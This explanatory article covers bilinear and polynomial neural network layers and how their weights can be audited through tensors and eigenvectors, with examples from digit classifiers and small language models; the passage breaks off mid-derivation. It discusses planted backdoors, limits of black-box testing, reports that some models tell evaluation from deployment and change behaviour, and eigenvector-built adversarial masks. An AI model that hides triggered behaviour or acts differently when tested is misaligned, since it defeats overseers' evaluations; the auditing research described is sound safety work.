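# Polynomial activations and the auditing of neural networks from their weights

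## What a weight-based audit is and why ordinary activations block it

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The people who trained the network generally do not know what rule the resulting weights implement.

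A weight-based audit checks what a neural network does by studying its weights instead of running it on a sample of inputs. This is appealing because the weights determine the network's behaviour on every possible input, including inputs nobody has thought of trying. In most networks, however, one small component, the activation function, makes it hard to get from the weights to a usable statement about all those inputs. Polynomial networks do without that component. Their only nonlinear operation is multiplication, so their outputs are polynomials in their inputs, and an auditor can in principle use algebra to calculate the coefficients from the weights.

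### Layers, weights and activation functions

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and processes it in stages called layers. A standard layer first computes weighted sums of the numbers in the list x it receives, such as 2x₁ − 3x₂. The weights form a matrix W, and the list of weighted sums is the product Wx. The layer often adds a constant, called a bias, to each sum, then applies an activation function to each one separately. A neuron is one weighted sum together with its activation.

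Without an activation function, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. If the first layer computes Wx and the second multiplies the result by V, the output is (VW)x, and VW is just another matrix. The simplest activation function in common use is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). GELU and Swish are smoother alternatives that multiply z by a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as z grows.

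### Two neurons, three formulas

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When each input is 0 or 1, the output is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. For other inputs, the formula depends on which neurons are active (have a positive output).

| Inputs | Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
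| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | first only | x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ > 1 | both | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

Raising x₁ can therefore raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, and predicting which requires the input as well as the weights. The original expression with its two ReLUs holds for every input, but ReLU(a + b) does not generally equal ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), so we cannot multiply out and collect terms across neurons.

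With two neurons, an auditor can list the cases. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) does this for an XOR network, which also has three regions, each with its own formula, but calls the exercise "wildly impractical" for real networks. In experiments, the number of regions typically grows as a power of the number of neurons, but the exponent is the number of inputs, which for images is often a thousand or more. A network of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes, and 30 neurons already allow more than a billion.

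Even counting the regions is hard. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that the exact count is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). This means that no algorithm can count the regions of every such network in a reasonable time unless a widely held conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. Using GELU or Swish instead doesn't help, because they curve continuously and so leave no finite list of linear formulas to enumerate.

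### Polynomials and tensors

A polynomial is an expression made only by adding and multiplying, such as 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − 5. Its degree is the largest number of input factors multiplied together in any term, which is two here. Adding the term x₁²x₂ would make it three. Coefficients matter for auditing because they describe a polynomial completely. Two polynomials give the same output on all real inputs exactly when their coefficients match after like terms are collected.

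Tensors are a convenient place to keep those coefficients. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and that number is its order. The list (4, 7) has order one. A matrix has order two, since it takes a row and a column to pick out an entry. A 2 × 2 × 2 block of eight numbers has order three. Take the polynomial

x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂²

and let the entry in row i and column j of a matrix multiply xᵢxⱼ. The rows are then (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with the −2 split evenly between the two entries that both multiply x₁x₂. A polynomial of degree three needs three indices for its inputs, and so on upwards. Constants and lower-degree terms fit into the same scheme if one appends a fixed 1 to the input, since 3x₁ is the same as 3 · x₁ · 1. A layer with several outputs needs one further index to say which output is meant.

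The polynomial above equals (x₁ − x₂)². It also computes XOR, giving 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Unlike the ReLU network, it uses one formula for every input.

### From gated linear units to the bilinear layer

The layer that produces such polynomials came out of work on performance, not auditing. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gated linear unit, or GLU. It applies two matrices to the same input, passes one of the results through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry:

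GLU(x) = σ(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here σ is the sigmoid and ⊙ is the entrywise product, so (2, −1) ⊙ (3, 4) = (6, −4). The sigmoid side acts as a gate that shuts off entries of Vx where its value is close to 0 and lets them through where its value is close to 1.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried other functions in the sigmoid's place. Swish gives SwiGLU, which Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe as prevalent in competitive language models. Another of Shazeer's variants has no gate function at all:

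Bilinear(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

A third matrix then combines the products into the layer's output. Dauphin and colleagues had already suggested dropping the function, crediting the idea to 2007 work by Mnih and Hinton. Without the function, each product is one weighted sum times another, which is a polynomial of degree two. If W and V are both the single row (1, −1), the layer computes (x₁ − x₂)², the XOR polynomial again.

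The bilinear variant performed well in Shazeer's tests. He offered no theory of why multiplicative layers work and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood.

### The gap that bilinear layers were meant to close

The case for using these layers to understand networks grew out of research on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the standard layers described above, which process each position separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out to reverse engineer transformers, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. They studied only models with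 at most two layers and no MLPs.

This restriction made the algebra work because an attention layer is a linear map once we know how strongly each position attends to every other. Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply out the whole model into a sum of paths from input word to output word and inspect the matrix for each path. Among other things, they found "induction heads", attention components that look back to an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next.

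Elhage and colleagues could not extend their analysis of attention layers to the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They wrote that the GELU activation "means we can't linearize through MLP layers as we did attention ...". The remaining option was to interpret neurons one at a time, and they had had little success with that. They called the omission of MLPs a major weakness of their work.

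Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed changing the layer instead of the method of analysis. He writes the output of any layer with an entrywise activation as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where the "modifier" m(x) lists the factors by which the activation scales each sum. For ReLU the factors are ones and zeros. In the two-neuron network above, the input (1, 0) gives the modifier (1, 0) and the input (1, 1) gives (1, 1). To understand the layer, one would want to know how m(x) depends on x, but in general the only way to obtain m(x) is to run the input through the activation, which is circular because the activation is what needs explaining. In a bilinear layer the modifier is a second matrix times x, and an analyst can read that matrix without running any inputs.

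Sharkey used this substitution to extend the sum over paths to a one-layer transformer with an MLP. The bilinear layer multiplies two copies of its input, so each new term combines two routes. A word can reach both sides of the product directly, both through attention heads, or one side directly and the other through an attention head. The formula still contains the softmax, the non-polynomial function that turns attention scores into proportions, so it is linear algebra only when the attention patterns are held fixed. A fully polynomial transformer also needs a different attention layer.

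Researchers suspect that networks represent far more features (meaningful properties of the input) than they have neurons, perhaps exponentially more, in which case nobody could list them all. Sharkey's more speculative hope was that it might be enough to understand how a bilinear layer constructs features, since every output feature is a sum of pairwise interactions between input features. The note was theoretical and examined no trained model. Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, later ran experiments in which they split a layer's weights into eigenvectors. They contrast this with the now dominant approach, which collects a network's internal activations over a dataset and sorts them into features. That approach shows which features are present but not how the weights form them.

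### What testing can miss

Auditing a network's weights is worthwhile because running the network on many inputs may not be enough to establish how it behaves. The two XOR networks are a small example. They agree on all four inputs made of zeros and ones, so a tester who tried only those would call them identical. But at (½, ½) the ReLU network outputs 1 and the polynomial network outputs 0, and at (2, 0) the ReLU network outputs 0 and the polynomial network outputs 4.

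The gap matters most when someone has deliberately planted a behaviour. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a small bilinear network to recognise photographed digits and planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. In the training phase that planted it, a tenth of the images carried a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. The network learned to classify 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

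More tests help only if some of them contain the trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows this for models whose behaviour depends on a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. An evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk of such a model as long as the expected number of triggering test inputs stays bounded. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a random test of 100,000 inputs misses it about nine times in ten. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can also now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour in response.

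Testing works better when the right answers are known in advance. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model limited to 150 test requests per network found the hidden trigger in only one of three networks. But comparing the networks' decisions with the written clinical protocol on about 400,000 requests separated every flawed network from every healthy one, even though those requests left out the trigger's range. Running all 21 networks, which had 433 parameters each, took 0.4 seconds. The protocol supplied the correct decision for every request, but there is no such protocol for a language model.

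The weights of ordinary networks can still be read in part. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, the plain-text weights of two small language models and asked which one was poisoned, without letting it run any code. It identified a model poisoned throughout training in all 10 runs, and one poisoned by extra training afterwards in 7 of 10, which is too few to rule out guessing. It never found the trigger or correctly described what the trigger did. Two language models had more success with a network that Astra itself had written to play the game Breakout. They translated it into a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But training rarely produces a network as tidy as this one, which followed an explicit plan and had only 815 non-zero weights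 out of 20,486.

### Three audit questions

"What does this network do?" is too loose a question to have an exact answer. Three narrower ones do.

To say what a network computes, an auditor needs a description that holds for every input and that a person can use. For the XOR polynomial, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is such a description. Goworek and colleagues' experiment did not provide one, because it could show that a model was suspicious but not what the model would do.

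**Do two networks compute the same function?** This question arises when a developer updates a model and wants to know what else changed, or when a researcher proposes a simplified version of a network as an explanation of it. Comparing the weights one by one is not enough, because different weights can give the same function. For example, the products (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and (2x₁ − 2x₂)(½x₁ − ½x₂) share no weights, but both expand to x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂².

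**Can the output ever pass a given limit?** To answer this, the auditor has to specify both the limit and the set of inputs. If x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so (x₁ − x₂)² never exceeds 1. This argument is a certificate, meaning a proof that covers every input in the stated set. Without the restriction on inputs, the polynomial has no upper limit, whereas the two-neuron ReLU network never exceeds 1 for any input, as one can check from its three formulas. With a polynomial network, the auditor doesn't have to work through a list of cases, but finding the largest value of a polynomial in thousands of variables can still be hard.

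## One bilinear layer written as a third-order tensor

The coefficients of a single bilinear layer form a third-order tensor, with one index for the output and two for the pair of inputs. Fixing the output index leaves a matrix, which linear algebra can decompose exactly. Pearce and colleagues did this for small image classifiers and for language models of up to 335 million parameters. The weights alone were enough for them to work out much of what the image classifiers had learned, but they also needed data for the language models.

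### The interaction matrix

Each neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the input, w·x and v·x, where w is a row of the matrix W and v is the same row of V. Multiplying out gives

(w·x)(v·x) = Σ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The sum runs over all pairs i and j, and wvᵀ is the matrix with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. For example, if w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the neuron computes x₁x₂ and its matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Stacking the matrices of all the neurons produces the third-order tensor, which Sharkey derived index by index in his 2023 note.

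The layer's outputs are weighted sums of its neurons. If neuron k enters an output with weight uₖ, the matrix for that output is the same weighted sum of the neurons' matrices:

Q = u₁w₁v₁ᵀ + u₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …

The output is then xᵀQx. Q is called the interaction matrix because it records how each pair of inputs contributes to the chosen output. An auditor can choose any output direction, and each direction has its own matrix. In a network that recognises digits, the direction could be the score for "5", or the score for "5" minus the score for "3".

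The tensor for one layer is small enough to write out in full. In Pearce and colleagues' digit classifier, the bilinear layer takes 512 inputs and the network produces ten scores, so the tensor has 10 × 512 × 512 entries, or about 2.6 million.

Different matrices can describe the same output. If we swap w and v in the example above, the neuron still computes x₁x₂, but the rows of its matrix are now (0, 0) and (1, 0). To remove this ambiguity, write Qᵀ for Q with its rows and columns exchanged, and split Q into two parts:

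Q = ½(Q + Qᵀ) + ½(Q − Qᵀ)

The left part is symmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns changes nothing. The right part, A, changes sign under this exchange, so Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx. It must therefore be zero for every input x, so A contributes nothing to the output and we can discard it. Both versions of x₁x₂ then leave the same symmetric matrix, with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0).

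The symmetric matrix is unique because it holds the polynomial's coefficients, with the coefficient of each product xᵢxⱼ split evenly between two entries. Two bilinear layers therefore agree on an output for every input exactly when their symmetric interaction matrices for that output are equal.

So far every term has had exactly two input factors, which means that flipping the sign of the whole input never changes the output. Biases lift this restriction. With biases b and c the layer computes

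(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx + b ⊙ c

which has pairwise, linear and constant terms. The fixed 1 appended to the input again keeps everything in a single matrix, with b as an extra column of W and c as an extra column of V. The neuron (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2), for example, equals x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + x₂ + 2. Its symmetric matrix on the input (x₁, x₂, 1) has the rows (0, ½, 1), (½, 0, ½) and (1, ½, 2), with the linear and constant terms in the last row and column. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models, because doing so did not harm performance.

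### The output as a sum of squares

An interaction matrix with 512 rows has more than 130,000 distinct entries, too many to read one by one. Its eigenvectors give a shorter description. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches, shrinks or flips without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A symmetric matrix with n rows has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, all with real eigenvalues. If we scale the eigenvectors e₁, …, eₙ to length 1 and call the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, then

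Q = λ₁e₁e₁ᵀ + … + λₙeₙeₙᵀ

and the output becomes

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + … + λₙ(eₙ·x)²

Each term is the square of the input's component along one eigenvector, multiplied by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The terms sum to exactly the layer's output for every input.

The product x₁x₂ shows how this works. Multiplying its symmetric matrix by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue +½. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −½. Both vectors have length √2, and dividing by that length before squaring gives

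x₁x₂ = ½ · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

At x = (3, 2), the right-hand side is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6, which matches 3 × 2. If x₂ is 0, the two squares are equal and cancel. A product of two inputs is large only when both are present, and in this form it appears as a pair of eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign.

The XOR polynomial (x₁ − x₂)² has only one non-zero eigenvalue, 2, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. Either input alone makes the square large, but together they cancel. In general, an eigenvector has positive and negative entries, and its squared term is large when the input matches one group or the other but not both. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the term raises or lowers the output.

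### What it costs to drop small eigenvalues

If only a few eigenvalues are large, an auditor can keep those terms and ignore the rest. Suppose the largest dropped eigenvalue, ignoring its sign, has size ε. The error is the sum of the dropped terms, so it is at most ε times the sum of their squared components (eᵢ·x)². Because the eigenvectors are at right angles and have length 1, Pythagoras's theorem says that these squares add up to at most ‖x‖², the squared length of the input. Therefore

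error ≤ ε‖x‖²

for every input x. No smaller bound of this form is possible, because an input that points along the dropped eigenvector reaches it. For x₁x₂, dropping the negative term leaves ¼(x₁ + x₂)², which is 0 at (1, −1) where the true output is −1. The bound is ½ × 2 = 1, exactly the error.

An auditor can use the bound to certify a classifier's choice between two digits. The score for "5" minus the score for "3" has its own interaction matrix and eigenvalues. If the shortened sum for that difference exceeds ε‖x‖² on some input, the full layer also scores "5" above "3" there. The bound may be very loose for ordinary inputs because it covers every input of a given length, including those unlike any real image. Pearce and colleagues suggest that weight-based methods could lead to proven limits on a layer's output, but their evidence for dropping eigenvalues comes from test accuracy.

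### What the eigenvectors of an image classifier look like

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. A linear map turned each image's 784 pixels into 512 numbers, a bilinear layer processed them, and another linear map produced ten scores, one per class. The bilinear layer was the only nonlinear part, so one interaction matrix per class described how the whole network computed that class's score. Passing an eigenvector of one of these matrices back through the first linear map turns it into a picture.

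Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the largest was 0.14 and the most negative was −0.18. The top two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, at slightly different heights, and the next two responded to the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors mostly responded to features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right where the horizontal stroke should be. For clothing, the leading eigenvectors were edge detectors for particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. They relied on the cancelling described above, since an edge has something on one side and nothing on the other.

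The terms can also explain individual decisions. One badly drawn 5 received about equal support from the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8. The network still classified it correctly, because the negative eigenvectors counted much less against 5 than against 6 or 8. The network misclassified a 2 as a 7 because its straight top and steep stroke activated the leading eigenvector for 7 more strongly than those for 2.

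But reading one eigenvector at a time can mislead. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) looked up which images most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1, and the first three were all 4s. A negative eigenvector for 1 responded to horizontal lines across the middle, which 4s have and 1s don't, so it probably cancelled the mistake. Another eigenvector for 1 had positive and negative parts that resembled 1s with different slants. Because its term is a square, this single eigenvector responded to either slant.

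### Do the same eigenvectors come back?

Eigenvectors would be a poor description of what a network had learned about digits if they changed completely from one training run to the next. Pearce and colleagues trained models of six widths, from 30 to 1,000, five times each, and compared eigenvectors of the same rank across runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the top eigenvector, the similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on width, and was generally higher for wider models.

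The workshop paper had used a more lenient comparison, which matched each eigenvector with the most similar one in another model, whatever its rank. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found similarities of about 0.9 between models of width 300 for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit. Matches between a model of width 300 and one of width 30 were much weaker, at 0.5 to 0.6, although the eigenvectors could still look alike when shown as images.

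Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, repeated the procedure on both datasets with a modified layer. Again a few eigenvalues dominated, and the most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear network. However, they had put a nonlinear function back into the gate, so the sum of squares no longer exactly equals the layer's output. Eigenvectors can therefore look sensible even when the decomposition lacks the exactness that the bilinear formula guarantees.

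Accurate classification requires only a few of the eigenvectors. In the workshop paper's model of width 300, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and the reduction shrank roughly exponentially as more were kept. Pearce and colleagues later reported a drop of 0.01% with "only a handful" retained. These are strong results for typical digits, but the discarded terms could include a response to a rare trigger without affecting average accuracy. The bound ε‖x‖² covers such inputs, but it may be too loose to help.

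### Finding faults in the weights

When Pearce and colleagues trained the digit classifier without added noise, its leading eigenvectors put large weights on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have any ink. The network had overfitted to accidental details of its training images, which was visible in the pictures of the eigenvectors but hardly showed in the accuracy scores. Adding random noise to the inputs during training removed the large weights near the edge and made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

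Test accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% with moderate noise, and 97.2% with noise that heavily distorted the digits. The model trained without noise was slightly more accurate than the one trained with the strongest noise, even though its weights showed much more overfitting. The pictures also showed that dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off neurons during training, did not remove the overfitting even at high settings. Shifting the training images only made the patches smoother.

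The paper is less consistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. According to its main text, more noise leaves fewer large eigenvalues, but measurements in an appendix show that it leaves more. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, did reduce the number of important eigenvectors. This makes an audit less work, because someone has to look at each one.

Pearce and colleagues then used the eigenvectors to attack the classifier. They computed a faint pattern, or mask, that makes the network misread a digit when added to the image. An eigenvector is a poor mask because it overlaps with other eigenvectors, including those for other digits. So they took the top ten positive eigenvectors and solved for a mask whose dot product was 1 with one chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. Computing the mask required no training and no runs of the network.

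Masks built from eigenvectors for the digit 3 lowered accuracy significantly more than masks with the same pixel values in random positions, and the network output "3" more often, even though it had been trained on noisy images. For a model trained without noise, the mask still worked when it was confined to edge pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images. The overfitted patches could therefore be exploited in a part of the image that ordinary test digits rarely occupy. Testing the masks is also more demanding than looking at pictures of the eigenvectors, because the formula guarantees that moving an input along an eigenvector changes that eigenvector's term, but not that the change will be big enough to alter the decision.

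### Recovering a hidden rule

Looking for strokes in a digit classifier is easy in one respect, because everyone knows what digits look like. A harder test came from a 2023 public challenge, which supplied a small network trained to sort MNIST images into two groups and asked people to work out the secret rule behind the labels. Casper later revealed the rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He had picked one image of a 1 and measured its pixel-by-pixel distance to every other image. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and those in between got the label 0.

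Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved Casper's challenge in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*. They ran the network on the dataset and studied the activations of a layer with 200 neurons. They found 48 neurons that detected the chosen image of a 1, 31 that detected its photographic negative, and 121 that did nothing useful. Their reconstructed rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. They had a hint, because Casper had published the image behind the rule. He later regretted this because it let one person find the rule just by playing with the model.

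Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the original network because it wasn't bilinear, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. They decomposed the score for "true" minus the score for "false". The largest eigenvalue was 0.19, and the next largest in magnitude was −0.04. The eigenvector for the largest looked like the target image. Its term in the score is a square, so the term is large for images close to either the target or the target's negative, which matches the task's rule. The smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

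Here the whole rule could be read from the weights, without any images or hints. But the task suited the method unusually well, because "close to this picture or to its negative" is almost exactly what one squared term computes. Pearce and colleagues also knew the answer beforehand. The model also needed biases to learn the similarity threshold. Without them it learned other quadratic patterns in the data, which did not generalise well.

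### Can eigenvectors be edited separately?

Within one output, deleting an eigenvector removes its term and leaves all the others unchanged, but it may not remove a separate piece of what the network has learned. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* that training tends to keep such pieces apart. They model training as a smooth process that pulls the interaction matrix towards a target matrix, which they split into components much like the eigenvector terms above. If the learned matrix has the same component directions as the target, each component moves towards its target size without affecting the others. Someone editing the network could then remove a component by setting its target size to zero and training.

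The proof depends on those directions lining up, which Nema and colleagues expect when the initial weights are small. It also assumes that training compares the two matrices directly, whereas a real classifier is trained only on its errors on examples. The proof gives a reason why components might separate in tasks with a simple algebraic structure, but it is weaker evidence that they would in a language model.

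Pearce and colleagues say that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning, and they expect the requirement that eigenvectors be orthogonal to cause trouble when many eigenvalues are large. The features a network learns need not be orthogonal, and when they aren't, eigenvectors may split one feature or blend several. In the workshop paper, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg gave the example of digits that each occupied only one quarter of the image. They would expect a single eigenvector to combine unrelated patterns from all four quarters.

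### Two layers, and why language models are harder

All of this requires an output direction whose meaning the auditor already knows. In a one-layer digit classifier, the ten digit scores provide such directions. In a deeper network, an early layer's outputs feed into the next layer, and nobody has labelled them.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg worked backwards through a digit classifier with two bilinear layers. They decomposed the second layer for a chosen digit, then treated each resulting eigenvector as an output direction of the first layer and decomposed the first layer for that direction. For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue. For 6, the positive one led back to sharp strokes specific to a 6, while the negative one led back, among other things, to vague shapes resembling a 6. They suspect that this helps the classifier reject lookalikes,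 which match the vague shapes that lower the score for 6 but lack the sharp strokes that would offset the reduction.

However, the number of eigenvectors multiplies with each layer. At width 300, two layers can give each digit 300 × 300 = 90,000 eigenvectors. The method also covers only networks made entirely of bilinear layers, which excludes language models because they also have attention. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did not expect the method to scale to large models without improvements.

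The researchers made some progress with a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories. In such a model, the output directions are the vectors that score each possible next word, so they need no labelling. Using only the weights of one attention head, the researchers searched for pairs of words that raised the score of the opening quotation mark. In 99 of the 100 strongest pairs, a verb of speaking such as "say" or "shout" came before a comma or a colon.

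Their eigenvectors for the word "swim" required subtracting the average score of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", to remove patterns common to all verbs. One positive eigenvector then responded to water animals, and a negative one to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The strongest positive one responded to two contexts, the phrase "love to" and putting on clothes, presumably because "swim" also begins "swimsuit". A language model's eigenvectors can't be viewed as images, so they interpreted each one by looking up the stories that activated it most. The descriptions therefore depend on data, although the eigenvectors came from the weights.

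### Features in a deeper language model

In their later paper, Pearce and colleagues studied a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. To find meaningful output directions, they fell back on sparse autoencoders, the dominant way to sort recorded activations into features. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild each recorded list of activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. A direction that is active only in recognisable situations, such as after the word "not", becomes a candidate feature. Here the dictionaries had four times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, with 30 active at a time, and training used about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words).

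With dictionaries for both the inputs and the outputs of a bilinear layer, we can measure how features combine. If Q is the interaction matrix for an output feature, and f and g are input features, then fᵀQg measures how strongly f and g together raise or lower that output feature. In a standard layer, this number would depend on the rest of the input.

Pearce and colleagues describe in detail one case that they say they cherry-picked. Two output features in the fourth layer, which they call "not-good" and "not-bad", fire on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The "not-good" feature raises the probability of positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice", as in "it was not safe", and the "not-bad" feature does the same for negative words. The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

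The interactions behind "not-good" look like a logical AND. Features for negation interact strongly with features that predict negative words, but neither kind has much effect by itself. If the story so far suggests something bad and the current word is "not", the layer shifts its prediction towards something good. The two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, like those of the product x₁x₂. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their terms cancel. When a negation feature is also present, the positive term becomes much larger than the negative one.

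This is a plausible mechanism for a simple piece of language, found in the weights once the features were available. It only partly explains when the feature fires. The output of the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 at large activations, so a straight-line fit would explain about 44% of the variation overall and 58% at large activations.

### How few eigenvectors does a feature need?

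To check whether other features were as simple, Pearce and colleagues examined the output features of one layer, about two thirds of the way up, in each of three models. These were the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. They compared each feature's activation with a prediction from only the top eigenvectors of its interaction matrix. With a single eigenvector, the correlation averaged about 0.65, and it rose steadily as they added more. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75.

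These correlations cover only inputs where the feature was active. The focus was mainly on large activations, and the correlations for inactive features were generally lower because noise dominated them. This leaves a gap for an audit, because the score would not reveal if two eigenvectors wrongly predicted that a feature would be active on many inputs where it was inactive.

The results also depended heavily on the dictionary. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and repeated the test with two eigenvectors.

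| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

All five cases used the same language model weights and differed only in the dictionary. The mean correlation more than tripled, even though the dictionary hardly improved by the usual measure of quality. Whether a layer looks simple therefore depends on which directions the researcher examines, and here those directions came from training a second network on recorded text.

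The language-model analysis depends on data as well as weights. Given two feature dictionaries, the weights exactly determine the interactions between features. But the dictionaries come from a sample of text, and people work out what each feature means by reading the passages where it is active. If a backdoor's trigger never appeared in that text, the dictionary might have no feature for it, and nobody would know to compute the corresponding interaction matrix. The dictionaries also reconstruct the activations imperfectly, so the list of interactions omits some of what the layer does. Pearce and colleagues name the reliance on data as a limitation but conclude that weight-based interpretability is viable "even for large language models". Their largest model had 335 million parameters, and they analysed one layer at a time in each language model.

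They suggest searching for a dictionary in the bilinear tensor itself, which would not require directions to be at right angles. They could also extract the tensor's most important output directions without any prior features, using a higher-order singular value decomposition, but they tried this only on MNIST. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead replaces the sparse autoencoder with a bilinear one. Its features are polynomials, so their shape can be worked out from the autoencoder's weights, and they can describe curved sets of activations as well as single directions. The features still come from fitting a model's activations, and the paper leaves for future work testing whether removing them changes the model's behaviour.

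## Stacked layers and attention as one large polynomial

Substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial, so researchers can analyze a polynomial network of any depth with algebra, but the polynomial's size makes this difficult. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree, each attention layer multiplies it by five, and even two layers can have billions of coefficients. Researchers therefore keep each layer's small tensor and calculate properties of the whole network from these tensors.

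### Stacking two layers

Take a first layer with two outputs,

h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)² and h₂ = x₁²

and a second layer that multiplies them, y = h₁h₂. Substituting gives

y = x₁²(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁⁴ − 2x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂²

Each layer has degree two, but the output has degree four, because the second layer multiplies two quantities that are already products of two inputs. A third layer would raise the degree to eight, and L layers give degree 2ᴸ. Without biases, every term has exactly 2ᴸ factors. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) warns that this restriction harms generalisation, since real problems often depend on terms of lower degree. Appending the constant 1 to the input removes the restriction, as it does in a single layer, and allows terms of any degree up to 2ᴸ.

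The tensors combine in the same way. Let A[a; i, j] be the entry of the first layer's tensor for output a and inputs i and j, and let B be the second layer's tensor. The stacked network then has the tensor

T[k; i, j, l, m] = Σ B[k; a, b] · A[a; i, j] · A[b; l, m]

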